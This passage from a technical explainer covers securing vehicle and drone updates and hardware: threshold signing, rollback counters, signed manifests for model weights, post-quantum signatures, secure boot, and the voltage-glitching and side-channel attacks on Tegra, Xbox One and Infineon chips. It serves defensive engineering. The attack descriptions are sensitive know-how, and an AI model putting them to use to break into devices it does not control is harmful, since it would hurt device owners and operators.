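The table also shows why partial verification is a poor choice for anything that steers the vehicle or runs its model. A bug in the primary's software could give an attacker control of many primaries at once, leaving only the director's online keys to protect the weaker computers. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for every safety-critical part. Computers that use partial verification also don't process root metadata, so they have no truly secure way to replace a stolen key over the air.

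If the director's keys leak, the developer uses its offline root keys to authorize new ones. Uptane's guide also recommends bringing the vehicles in, because it is hard to confirm remotely that a compromised computer has accepted the repair. A car owner can drive to a dealership, but an operator with vehicles spread across an ocean may have to wait months to bring them in, which is a good reason to put more effort into protecting the keys.

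### Requiring several signatures

A role can require signatures from several people, each with a separate key. Suppose that five people hold root keys, that any three can sign, and that over some period a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key. There are ten ways to pick three keys from five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least three is

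10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%, against 5% for a single key.

The same calculation for other rules, including those that Uptane's guide gives as examples, shows what each one buys.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Keys the developer can lose and still sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 9.75% | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.048% | 1 |
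| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.0015% | 3 |

The guide suggests requiring signatures from 5 of 8 keys for root and 3 of 4 for the image repository's targets role. For suppliers it suggests at least 1 of 2, so that losing one key doesn't stop their updates. But 1 of 2 nearly doubles the risk of theft compared with a single key, because an attacker can use either one. The guide advises a higher threshold where a supplier's key can affect more computers, which surely applies to a supplier of navigation software or weights.

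Extra online keys add nothing, because an intruder on the server can use all of them. Offline keys can also be compromised together. If all five are in one building, a burglar may get them all at once. If one administrator looks after three of them, a thief only has to bribe or deceive that person. Suppose each key's total risk is still 5%, but this now includes a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five. The chance that the thief can sign rises from 0.12% to about 1.06%, nearly all of it from the shared event. Adding three more keys would barely help, but moving two of the five to another city might.

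Build servers are the hardest part of the signing process to keep separate. Each of the five signers signs a fingerprint shown on a screen without reading the firmware itself. If all five fingerprints come from the same build server, an intruder there can get all five signers to sign a malicious file without stealing any keys.

### Keeping old software out

Old updates have genuine signatures, so a signature check alone will let an attacker reinstall a version with a known vulnerability. TUF's version numbers stop an attacker from replaying old metadata, but an attacker who has the director's keys can sign new metadata that points to an old file. Uptane prevents this by giving each file a *release counter*, signed with the offline keys. A unit refuses any file whose counter is lower than that of the file it last installed.

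Developers sometimes need to go back to an earlier version when a new one is unreliable. If they never raise the counter, both they and a thief with the director's keys can freely reinstall earlier versions. Uptane's guide recommends raising the counter whenever a version must never be installed again. Developers can still restore an older file, but the holders of the offline keys have to sign it again with a higher counter.

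For the survey vehicle, the flaw might be in the weights. If someone finds that version 6 of the weights misreads a certain kind of mine as rock, and version 7 fixes this, the developer should raise the counter on the weights. Otherwise an attacker who can't forge anything may still be able to restore the flaw by reinstalling version 6.

If these numbers are stored in ordinary memory, a captor can rewrite them. The captor could also copy the whole memory early on and write it back later, restoring the old software and the old counter together. A hardware counter prevents this because it can only go up. One common kind is a row of tiny fuses in the chip, which cannot be restored once burnt. The start-up check rejects software whose number is lower than the count of burnt fuses. Blocking old versions matters even on a unit the captor already holds, because an old version with a known bug may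 be the easiest way to use the secret keys inside it.

A row of 32 fuses allows only 32 increases over the unit's life, so the developer should burn one only when a release fixes a serious vulnerability. The developer should also wait until the new version has started successfully. If the fuse burns first and the new version doesn't work, the unit has no software it is allowed to run.

### Putting weights and code in one manifest

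Weights need checks as strict as those for code, because anyone who can replace the weights can change what the vehicle recognises, and so what it does, without touching its code. Some common model formats can also contain executable code, so loading an unsigned model may mean running an unsigned program. Many developers still treat weights as data and send them by a separate route with weaker checks.

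Separate signatures on the firmware and the weights help, but they still allow a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines versions that were never released together. A single signed *manifest* that lists both prevents this. Uptane allows such a manifest, since its images may contain code, data or both. The hardware counter can then apply to the manifest's version number, so the chip doesn't need separate fuses for the weights.

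The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has designed a manifest format for small devices called Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT). A SUIT manifest identifies the kind of device it is for, lists each component with its fingerprint, and gives the steps for fetching, checking and starting the components. A component can be a block of weights or a program. The manifest also has a sequence number that must rise with each release, and one signature covers everything. SUIT does not by itself divide authority between two repositories, so a developer worried about a stolen online key would still want to combine it with something like Uptane.

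Model signing covers an earlier stage, when the training team hands the model to the team that builds the update. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool takes a fingerprint of every file in the model and signs the list, so the build team can verify that it has the files the training team released. That signature can't replace the manifest, because it doesn't specify which firmware the weights belong with. If the build team compresses the weights to fit the vehicle's processor, the fingerprints change and the team has to sign the new files.

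### A malicious build with a valid signature

In the best-known case of a compromised build, discovered in 2020, intruders planted a program on the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. The program waited for the compiler to start, swapped in one altered source file and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. More signers or stricter checks on customers' machines would not have helped, because the signature was genuine and the file was the one SolarWinds had released.

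The Uptane standard explicitly excludes attacks on the build system. It suggests combining Uptane with *in-toto*, in which the people or machines responsible for each step sign a record of what went in and what came out. The vehicle or the developer can then check that the compiled firmware came from reviewed source code. The Uptane community has approved Scudo, which combines the two. These records make it harder to slip in a file between steps, but a compromised build server can still sign a false record of its own step.

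A stronger check is to build the firmware twice, on servers with different administrators, and compare the fingerprints. This requires a *reproducible build*, which always gives identical bytes from the same source. If each signer gets the fingerprint from a different server, an intruder would have to compromise several servers in the same way to reach the signature threshold with a tampered build.

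Weights are harder to check this way. Training is expensive, and two runs on the same data rarely give identical numbers, because small differences in the order of calculations add up. A developer can usually repeat the final conversion of the trained weights for the vehicle's chip, but not the training itself. So a signature on weights is good evidence of who released them, but very little evidence that nobody tampered with the training data.

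Uptane's guide recommends testing each update on a few reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. This is useful for catching accidental faults but less useful against a careful attacker. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, and a hidden flaw in a model may appear only when a particular object is in view.

### An attack on the servers that needed no key

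Signatures also don't keep an update server running. In July 2025, attackers got into the servers behind "1001", modified firmware that Russian forces use on DJI drones, a Chinese make of consumer quadcopter. The firmware removes height and distance limits and hides the drone from detectors that rely on its identification signal. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* gives the fullest account of the attack. The volunteer group that develops the firmware does not publish it. Service centres install it from laptops that apparently receive new versions from the group's servers. The attackers displayed a false message on these laptops and then turned the servers off.

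The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers checked the firmware from the week before the attack, said nobody had altered it, and called the risk of malicious code "extremely low". Nobody outside the group has confirmed this, and it isn't public whether the firmware was signed. The developers still told hundreds of service centres to disconnect their terminals in case the attackers had kept access to them. This halted installations, even though no file is known to have been forged.

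Shakirov estimates that the stoppage delayed 500 to 560 drones a day, based on the group's own totals, which rose from 100,000 drones in August 2024 to 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 in late May. Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, considers the totals unverifiable. The stoppage may also have been short, since The Record later wrote that the breach had disabled the systems "briefly".

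With good signatures, the developers could have recovered by copying the last release to other servers or USB sticks, and the drones could have checked it themselves. Uptane doesn't depend on how an update is delivered. In 2015, Chrysler sent owners an update on USB drives after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. Terminals need the same care as servers, because if a drone will install anything a terminal gives it, an attacker could replace the firmware at any of the 400 or more service centres.

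### Signature schemes that have to last as long as the chip

The code that checks the first signature at start-up is often built into the chip, so no update can change it. A vehicle built in 2026 with a service life of 15 years will still be using that code in 2041. Most such chips use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which would fail against a large quantum computer. *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), from the American signals intelligence agency NSA, says that longer keys would not prevent this. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist. The NSA treats firmware signatures as more urgent than other uses because developers often lock in the algorithm for the life of the system.

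There are two main replacements. *Hash-based signatures* rely only on the kind of one-way function that already produces fingerprints. To sign one bit, the signer first picks two random secrets and publishes the fingerprint of each. Revealing one secret signs a 0, and revealing the other signs a 1. Anyone can check the revealed secret against its published fingerprint, but no one else can work out the one that is still hidden. Signing a 256-bit fingerprint takes 256 such pairs.

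Each set of pairs is safe for only one message. If the signer used the same set for two different messages, their fingerprints would differ in about half their bits, and the signer would have revealed both secrets at each of those positions, so a forger could choose either. Practical schemes such as LMS and XMSS make the signatures shorter and combine many one-time keys in a tree with one small public key. The signer must record which keys it has used and never restore a backup in which that record is out of date.

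A tree with 1,024 one-time keys is enough for firmware, since it would last nearly 20 years at one release a week. But Uptane's director signs new metadata at every request. If 1,000 vehicles check in daily, each of its online roles makes 365,000 signatures a year and would use up a tree of about a million keys in under three years. Requiring several signers makes key backups less necessary, since losing one key out of five doesn't stop the other four people from signing.

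*Lattice signatures* don't have this limit. They rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The standard one is ML-DSA, which the NSA approves for all signing, including firmware. Its drawbacks are less-studied mathematics and large signatures. At the strength the NSA requires, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. Each time the vehicle fetches a new timestamp over an acoustic link at 1,000 bits a second, the signature takes 37 seconds to send instead of half a second.

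American government deadlines are now close.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use the NSA's post-quantum algorithms |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners of national security systems must phase out equipment that can't support them |
| 31 December 2031 | The algorithms become mandatory in national security systems; other agencies' most important systems must use post-quantum signatures |
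| 2035 | Civilian agencies complete their migration |

The NSA allows exceptions to its dates, but slides by Stern (2026) show that the dates were still in place in March. The 2031 deadline for other agencies comes from a White House executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, and the final date comes from a budget office memo described in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. NIST, the American standards institute, published guidance in October on which systems to convert first, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026). Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late." None of this binds a company that sells delivery robots, but its chip suppliers will probably follow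 the same schedule.

Choosing a new algorithm too early is also risky. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, to the third round of a competition for additional standards. In July Anthropic published an attack on it that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack finds a hidden symmetry in the lattice and uses it to derive a working signing key from the public key. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK-256, a weakened version meant for testing, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, and took less than four hours on one large server. For HAWK-512, a full-strength version, it reports a drop from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far out of reach.

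HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. According to Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), they concluded that doubling its parameters would restore its security but make it uncompetitive. Anthropic said the attack does not extend to other NIST candidates or to lattice cryptography in general, so ML-DSA is unaffected. But HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and a manufacturer that built it into a chip that spring would have had a much smaller safety margin by August and no way to restore it.

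As a precaution, a developer can require two signatures that rely on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos list using diverse algorithms as one of Uptane's design principles. The NSA is sceptical of such *hybrids*, because security products fail more often through programming mistakes than through broken algorithms, and a second algorithm means more code. Both arguments are stronger for code in a chip, where the developer cannot replace a broken algorithm or a faulty program.

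A hash-based scheme is probably the better choice for the check built into the chip, because that check needs few signatures and hash-based schemes make the fewest mathematical assumptions. ML-DSA can go in the updatable software that checks the director's frequent messages. If someone breaks ML-DSA, the developer can send out a replacement signed with the hash-based scheme.

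## Secure boot and the faults that make it skip a check

A captor who has opened a unit can change its software without the update channel, by writing directly to the memory chip that stores it. Signatures help against this only if the unit checks them at every start, before it runs anything from that chip. *Secure boot* does this with a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the next before running it.

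### From the first instruction to the weights

The first check has to come from code the captor can't rewrite. When the power comes on, the processor starts by running the *boot ROM* (read-only memory), a small program that the chip maker built permanently into the silicon. Because it is permanent, nobody can repair a mistake in it after manufacture. The boot ROM and the key material fixed in the chip are the *root of trust*, because every later check depends on them.

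The boot ROM needs the vehicle maker's verification key, but the chip maker can't include it in the ROM because it sells the same chip to many customers. Instead, each customer burns its own value into a row of fuses, the same kind of one-way bits that rollback counters use. Fuses take up space, so this value is usually a fingerprint of the key. For example, a 3,072-bit RSA key has a 256-bit fingerprint. The full key can be stored in ordinary memory beside the software. If a captor swaps in a different key, its fingerprint won't match the fuses and the boot ROM will stop.

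Burning more fuses doesn't help the captor either. About half of the 256 fuses are already burnt and can't be restored, so the captor would need a key whose fingerprint has a 1 in each of those places. Any given key has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of meeting that condition.

For the survey vehicle in the last section, a start-up might go like this:

1. The boot ROM reads the maker's public key from memory, computes its fingerprint and compares that with the fuses.
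2. It copies the first bootloader into memory inside the chip, checks the signature and version number, and runs it.
3. The first bootloader switches on the main memory, then loads and checks a second bootloader, which does the same for the core of the operating system.
4. The operating system checks its files. Reading all of them at every start would take too long, so the maker computes a fingerprint for each 4-kilobyte block, then fingerprints of the lists of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it signs. The system can then check each block as a program reads it. With 16 gigabytes of files, that takes at most five fingerprint calculations per block.
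5. The program that runs the sonar model loads the weights, computes their fingerprint and compares it with the signed manifest.

Within each step, the program should copy the weights into memory and then check the copy. If it checks the stored file and then reads it again, a captor who has replaced the storage with their own device can supply genuine weights for the check and different ones for the second reading.

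If every stage works as intended, only signed software starts. An intruder who broke in over the network also loses control at the next restart and has to break in again. But secure boot, like signing, does not hide anything, and it can't make signed software safe once it is running. Unitree's Bluetooth bugs were in the company's own programs, which a perfect boot chain would have started as usual. Since the check on the weights comes last, a captor who defeats any earlier stage can remove that check.

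### Why one instruction matters so much

Even an elaborate signature check ends in a yes or no, and the processor acts on that answer in one or two instructions. A typical program jumps to an error routine if the answer is no, and otherwise continues to the next instruction, which starts the new software. If the processor fails to make the jump, it starts software whose signature it has just rejected.

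*Fault injection*, or *glitching*, is a way to cause such a failure on purpose. Transistors switch more slowly when the voltage falls, but each result still has to arrive before the chip's next clock tick. If someone briefly cuts the supply voltage, some results arrive too late, and the processor stores a wrong value or misreads an instruction. A captor controls the power supply, so this attack is always available in principle. A stronger signature scheme doesn't prevent it, because a post-quantum check ends in the same jump as an RSA check.

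Most glitches do nothing or crash the chip, but the captor can restart it and try again. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that an attacker does better with a glitch that works 1% of the time at hundreds of attempts a second than with one that works 10% of the time at three attempts a second. On average, the first succeeds in under a second and the second takes more than three seconds.

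Smart card makers were already adding protection against faults around 2000, and hackers used faults against the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox 360. Bittner and colleagues argue that makers of larger chips have largely ignored the threat, citing as evidence a chip used in cars.

### The factory bootloader in Nvidia's Tegra X2

Nvidia introduced the Tegra X2 in 2016 for machines that need a lot of computing power. It has been used in driver-assistance computers and the entertainment system in Mercedes cars. Voltage faults had already broken the security of its predecessor, the X1, the main chip in the Nintendo Switch. Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether the X1 was an isolated case.

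Part of the X2's boot ROM was readable, and in it the researchers found a second way to start the chip. If certain fuses marked a chip as faulty and under investigation at the factory, the boot ROM would wait for a program over a serial cable and run it with the highest privileges. It tested the program with a simple checksum, which catches transmission errors but does not verify who sent it. Chips that Nvidia sold had the fuses set so that this loader never ran. Only the fuse test kept it from running, and the researchers saw that one wrong jump, in either of two places, would bypass that test.

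An automated setup built from cheap, readily available parts searched for the right moment to cause the fault. The loader's prompt first appeared after about eight hours. Once the rough timing was known, the setup could activate the loader in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two.

The researchers then had the chip send them the protected part of its boot ROM, which contained, in encrypted form, the keys for decrypting Nvidia's first bootloader. During a normal start, the chip loads a second set of keys to decrypt the first set, then blocks any further reading of the second. The factory path never set that block, so the researchers could read the second set too, and they used both to decrypt the bootloader. They say an attacker could use the same material to decrypt the later boot stages that a vehicle maker had encrypted.

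Nvidia distributes the first bootloader as an encrypted file for customers to install, so the keys that decrypt it are presumably the same in every X2. A patent and some of Nvidia's published code also suggest that the boot ROM holds up to 63 further keys, one for each customer that asks. Customers use these keys to encrypt secrets before sending those secrets to a factory they don't trust. If so, the keys are shared across a whole fleet and nobody can replace them.

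Bittner and colleagues worked on a development kit and did not alter a car, but they described how an attacker could make the break last by fitting a small circuit that repeats the fault at every start. People already sell such implants for the Switch. An operator who recovers a lost vehicle should inspect the board as well as the software, because one with an implant could hold an exact copy of the official software and still run something else.

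Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable. It said all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The Jetson Orin computer from the drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia belongs to a newer generation, but it was unencrypted, so investigators did not need to attack its chip.

Researchers have since used a voltage fault against Tesla's Autopilot computer too. The chips in these cases had little protection against faults, so the Xbox One is a better test of what such protection can achieve.

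### The Xbox One after twelve years

A games console faces much the same threat as a captured drone, because its maker wants to protect it from an owner who has unlimited time and can open the case. The abstract of Chen's 2019 Microsoft talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, describes a design in which the processor treats everything it reads from flash memory, the hard drive and even main memory as untrustworthy. Most of the software was also replaceable. According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the Xbox One's keys changed between versions, so breaking one version would not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones.

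The exception was the security processor's boot ROM, which runs before everything else. It held only about 19 kilobytes of code, and Microsoft protected it unusually well. The chip had no working debug connection. The hardware confined each part of the start-up program to its own area of memory, which limited the damage from a fault in any one part. The program also paused for random lengths of time. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog summary, reports 37 such pauses, which made up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions in a start-up. It also describes 13 checkpoints that would stop the console if the program had skipped a step.

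Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013. In March 2026, at the RE//verse conference, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to break it with two voltage faults during the same start-up. The first made the processor skip the step that switches on memory restrictions. The second corrupted the processor's state while it was copying data from flash memory, so that it jumped to data Gaasedelen had put there and ran it as code. Because this happened before the signature checks, he could decrypt every stage of the firmware and load unsigned code at any level. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays Gaasedelen's conclusion that no update can fix the flaw.

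Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports from Gaasedelen's talk that each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both together worked about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings first took millions of trial runs. The CyberSec Guru says that the finished attack succeeds within one to 30 minutes. The two accounts agree if the equipment makes about ten attempts a second, since 10,000 attempts would then take 17 minutes. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* gives a much lower rate of one success in a million starts. At the same speed, a million starts would take more than a day. That figure may describe the search for settings rather than the finished attack.

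Twelve years is a very good result for a product that anyone could buy and take apart, but it probably overstates the difficulty of the attack. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which removed one common reason to attack a console. The CyberSec Guru says that Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never glitched anything before, so the break took one newcomer about two years. TechSpot calls it the first public breach of the console's hardware defences, but a military laboratory that had managed it earlier would have had no reason to publish.

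According to KitGuru, Gaasedelen said that the attack applies only to the original 2013 model. Later models have more protection. The slides for *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft talk, list glitch protection among the features of the Xbox One X, and The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had enabled voltage monitors by the end of 2014. Gaasedelen suspects that a fault could also defeat the logic that reads those monitors, but he has no plans to try. Later models are so far unbroken, but mostly because nobody has publicly made a serious attempt with this method.

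### Two DJI drones that resisted tampering

Some products withstand attack. *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), by the American security company OnDefend, covers two drones, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, with their handheld controllers and apps. OnDefend tested them from 21 October 2025 to 13 March 2026. It rated none of its findings as a critical, high or medium risk, and it found no workable way to hijack the drones. Its attempts to unlock the controllers or modify their firmware all failed.

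DJI paid for the assessment and badly needed a favorable result. A US law had required a security review of the company by December 2025, but no agency carried one out, and DJI lost the ability to get new models approved for sale. Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* quotes Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, saying "We commissioned this independent assessment". OnDefend took some steps to keep its work independent, buying the consumer drones without telling DJI and taking the others from a dealer's existing stock.

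The bigger limitation is that OnDefend lists no fault-injection test. It was mainly looking for hidden transmitters, data going to China and ways to take over a drone in flight, and it took the drones apart to identify their components and trace their radio signals. Its statement about firmware modification also concerns the controllers, although Digital Camera World extends it to the drones. The assessment is decent evidence that these products resist someone working through their software and radio links, but very little evidence that they resist a captor who has removed the main circuit board and can restart the chip 10,000 times.

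OnDefend also found that units shared a default Wi-Fi password, which DJI removed with an update. The "1001" firmware that Russian forces install shows that at least some DJI models have accepted modified software.

### Making faults harder to use

The simplest countermeasure is to check everything twice. If the program repeats the signature check, an attacker needs two successful faults in one start-up. If each fault works 1% of the time, independently of the other, then at ten attempts a second the average time to success rises from 10 seconds with one check to about 17 minutes with two, and each further check multiplies it by another 100.

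| Faults needed in one start-up | Chance per attempt | Average time at ten attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 28 hours |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 116 days |

These figures assume that the faults are independent, which is hard to ensure. If the two checks are next to each other in the program, one longer disturbance may disrupt both. A fault that sends the processor to the wrong place in the program, as Gaasedelen's second one did, can also skip any number of checks. The table leaves out the search for the right settings, which is often the slowest part of an attack. An attacker who can see that the first fault worked can tune the faults one at a time, so a good design gives no sign of partial success.

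Many programs store the result of a check as a number, where zero means "no" and anything else means "yes". A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so nearly every corrupted result counts as a yes. If the program accepts only one specific value as "yes", a random error will almost never produce it. This doesn't stop a fault that skips the jump based on that result, so it works best with repeated checks.

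Random delays make it harder to time a glitch. If the vulnerable instruction can run at any of 100 moments, a glitch that would have worked 1% of the time now works 0.01% of the time. The delays then protect about as well as one more check, provided that the attacker has no better signal for timing the glitch. The Xbox One's boot ROM had many random delays, but Gaasedelen found faint electrical signs of what the processor was doing and used them to time his glitches.

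A voltage monitor detects a drop in the supply voltage and resets the chip. An attacker could then need a disturbance large enough to cause an error but too small or brief for the monitor to detect. Nvidia has patented a version in which circuits on one power supply monitor another, so that a drop in one supply does not disable its own monitor. Bittner and colleagues think this is promising but warn that some glitches may still go undetected. A voltage monitor also can't detect a fault caused by a strong electromagnetic pulse near the chip if the supply voltage doesn't change.

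A drone's motors draw current in bursts, which can make the voltage dip in normal use and set off a voltage monitor. If the monitor reset the flight computer in mid-air, that would be worse than the attack. It would be sensible to make the monitor strictest during start-up, when the motors are off and the most valuable checks are running. Some chips avoid relying on voltage by running the same program on two processor cores, one slightly behind the other, and stopping if their results differ. Because of the delay, a single disturbance hits the two cores at different points in the program.

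Clearing secrets early limits what a successful fault can reach. The boot ROM should erase a key, or block access to it, as soon as it has used the key and before it runs any code that might take a different path. The X2's factory loader broke this rule. But a fault can also skip the instruction that blocks access, which is how researchers copied the X1's boot ROM. Hardware is safer if it starts with secrets blocked and requires an instruction to unblock them, because skipping that instruction leaves them blocked.

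The chip can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose it counts each start in non-volatile memory before the first check, resets the count after a successful start and permanently shuts down after 100 failures in a row. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts would then have about a 1% chance against each unit. With ten captured units, the chance of succeeding on at least one is nearly 10%, which is poor protection for a secret they all share. An unreliable battery might also cause enough failed starts to permanently disable a vehicle that nobody has attacked.

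Few of these options remain for a chip already in service. Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive parts of an X2 board with tough resin or metal shields and building in capacitors to smooth out sudden voltage drops. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker who needs to break only one unit could move the chip to a custom board. They also found most of the software countermeasures in leaked code for a revised version of the X1, so Nvidia had known about them, but the X2 had none of them.

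### What a captor gains beyond one unit

A captor who defeats secure boot can run any program on that unit. They can remove the check on the weights, load a different model and leave everything else looking normal. They would have to capture and open a second unit to do the same to it, because the maker's signing key was never stored on the first.

The damage spreads further if the unit holds secrets that others share, as the Philips lamps did. On the X2, the shared keys only decrypt software, so a captor who extracts them can search other makers' code for bugs but can't sign new versions.

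Other units may also trust the captured one. The captor's software can use that unit's login key, so the messages it sends will carry valid proof of origin. If neighbouring units act on whatever the captured unit reports, or accept commands from it, the captor can mislead or command them without breaking another chip. Each unit should therefore have as little authority as possible over anything beyond itself.

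An operator can also reduce the authority of a whole generation of hardware. In a forum summary of Gaasedelen's talk, mike_hearn notes that Microsoft's servers can still identify a console as the 2013 model, even if they can't determine what it is running. A fleet operator could use the same information to withhold new maps, mission keys or encrypted weights from any vehicle whose boot ROM has a published break. Those vehicles would be less useful, but the only full repair is to replace the chip.

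## Chips and enclosures that hide or erase keys

Secure boot does not hide a unit's secrets, such as its login key, so they need separate protection against a captor who can work on the hardware at a bench. *Tamper evidence* shows that someone has opened the unit, for instance by a torn seal. *Tamper resistance* makes opening it slow and expensive, with hard resin or a welded case. *Tamper response* detects the opening and erases the secrets.

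Tamper evidence is nearly useless on a drone that never comes back, because the operator will never see the seal. It helps with a delivery robot that goes missing overnight and is recovered, because an operator who sees a broken seal knows to look for an implant. Tamper resistance gives the operator time to cancel the unit's keys, but a captor with enough time can get through any resin. Only tamper response, which erases the secret, can keep it from someone with unlimited time, but it can also trigger by mistake.

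### Where the key is stored

The cheapest place for a key is *flash*, the rewritable memory that also holds the software. If the flash is a separate chip, a captor can read it with a clip and a cheap reader, as More and colleagues did with toy drones. Flash inside the processor is better because the maker can disable external reads. But the chip usually enforces this by checking a setting, and researchers have used fault injection to bypass that check on many common chips.

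Fuses can hold a secret key as well as a fingerprint. The processor can connect them directly to its cipher hardware, so that no program can read the key. Some fuses look different under a microscope once burnt. The difference is harder to see in *antifuses*, which conduct only after the maker has punched a tiny path through an insulator. Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the antifuses of its RP2350, a chip that sells for about a dollar, and announced four winners in January 2025. Three induced faults in the chip. The fourth, the security company IOActive, read the antifuses with a focused ion beam, which is expensive laboratory equipment, but a government captor would have it.

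A *secure element* is a small separate chip that holds a private key and makes signatures itself, so the key never has to leave the chip. A protective mesh covers its circuits, sensors detect abnormal voltage and light, and its calculations are designed to leak as little information about the key as possible. It typically costs a few dollars at most. Reading the key takes a specialist laboratory or a previously unknown side channel.

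A captor who controls the main processor can still make the secure element sign data, even without being able to read the key. If the secure element releases a decryption key to the main processor, the captor may be able to record that key on the wires between the two chips unless the designer has encrypted the link.

The remaining option is to store no key while the power is off. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) regenerates the key at each start from tiny manufacturing differences. It usually reads these from static memory (SRAM), whose cells each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Most cells settle the same way nearly every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

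Some cells change their minds between starts, so to speak, and a key with one wrong bit is useless. To correct these errors, the factory picks a random key and assigns several cells to each bit of it. For each cell it stores a public note of whether the cell agreed with that bit. At the next start, the chip combines the notes with the new cell values and takes a majority vote. Suppose that each cell flips 10% of the time and the key has 128 bits:

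| Cells per key bit | How often the key comes out wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 starts in 3 |
| 15 | 1 start in about 230 |
| 25 | 1 start in about 48,000 |

Real designs use more efficient codes than a simple vote. The public notes don't help a captor if each cell was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, but if the memory is biased, they leak part of the key. Cells also flip more often at temperatures far from the temperature at which the factory recorded them, so a vehicle that works in the Arctic needs a larger error-correction margin.

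A physically unclonable function (PUF) protects a key well while the unit is switched off. Once the chip has started, the key is in its circuits like any other, and a side-channel attack or malicious code can reach it. "Unclonable" is also an exaggeration, since in 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues used an ion beam to make one chip's SRAM start up with another's pattern.

### EUCLEAK

Secure elements go through some of the strictest evaluations in the industry. Under an international scheme called Common Criteria, approved laboratories attack a chip before it gets a certificate. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a private key from the secure element in a YubiKey, a small token for signing in to websites. The chip was made by Infineon, whose chips are also in passports and cars.

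The flaw was in how Infineon's software made ECDSA signatures, the common elliptic-curve kind. For each signature the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes

s = (h + r·d) / k,

keeping only remainders after division by a fixed public number *n*. Here *h* is the message's fingerprint, *d* is the private key, and *r* and *s* make up the signature. Anyone who learns a single *k* can work out *d*.

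A toy version has *n* = 11, *d* = 7, *h* = 3, *r* = 5 and *k* = 4. The chip computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11. It needs an *s* for which 4 × *s* also leaves remainder 5, so *s* = 4. Someone who knows that *k* was 4 can multiply it by *s* to get 16, which leaves remainder 5, so 3 + 5 × *d* must leave remainder 5 too. The only *d* below 11 that fits is 7.

To divide by *k*, Infineon's library used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which is a chain of ordinary divisions. With k = 4, it divides 11 by 4, then 4 by the remainder 3, then 3 by the remainder 1, and the answers are 2, 1 and 3. With k = 5, it needs only two divisions, and the answers are 2 and 5. The number and timing of the steps therefore depend on the secret *k*. The library first disguised *k* with a random mask, but the mask was too weak, and Roche could still recover *k* from electromagnetic emissions.

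The attack needed only a few minutes of measurement and about €10,000 of equipment. Roche's company, NinjaLab, stresses that it also requires physical access, custom software and skill, and advises people to keep using their tokens. That advice is sensible for someone worried about phishing, but someone who has captured a drone already has physical access, and has or can get the equipment, software and skill.

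Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had gone undetected in about 80 certification evaluations at the top two levels of resistance that Common Criteria tests for. The certificates still had some value, since the evaluations presumably caught many easier attacks. But the evaluations covered the same code repeatedly, so they probably amounted to fewer than 80 independent checks.

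The flaw extended beyond login tokens. Roche's later conference slides include the Optiga Trust M and Optiga TPM in the impact analysis. Infineon sells both chips for other companies to build into their products, which could include robots and vehicles. NinjaLab had not checked whether the attack worked on finished products such as cars.

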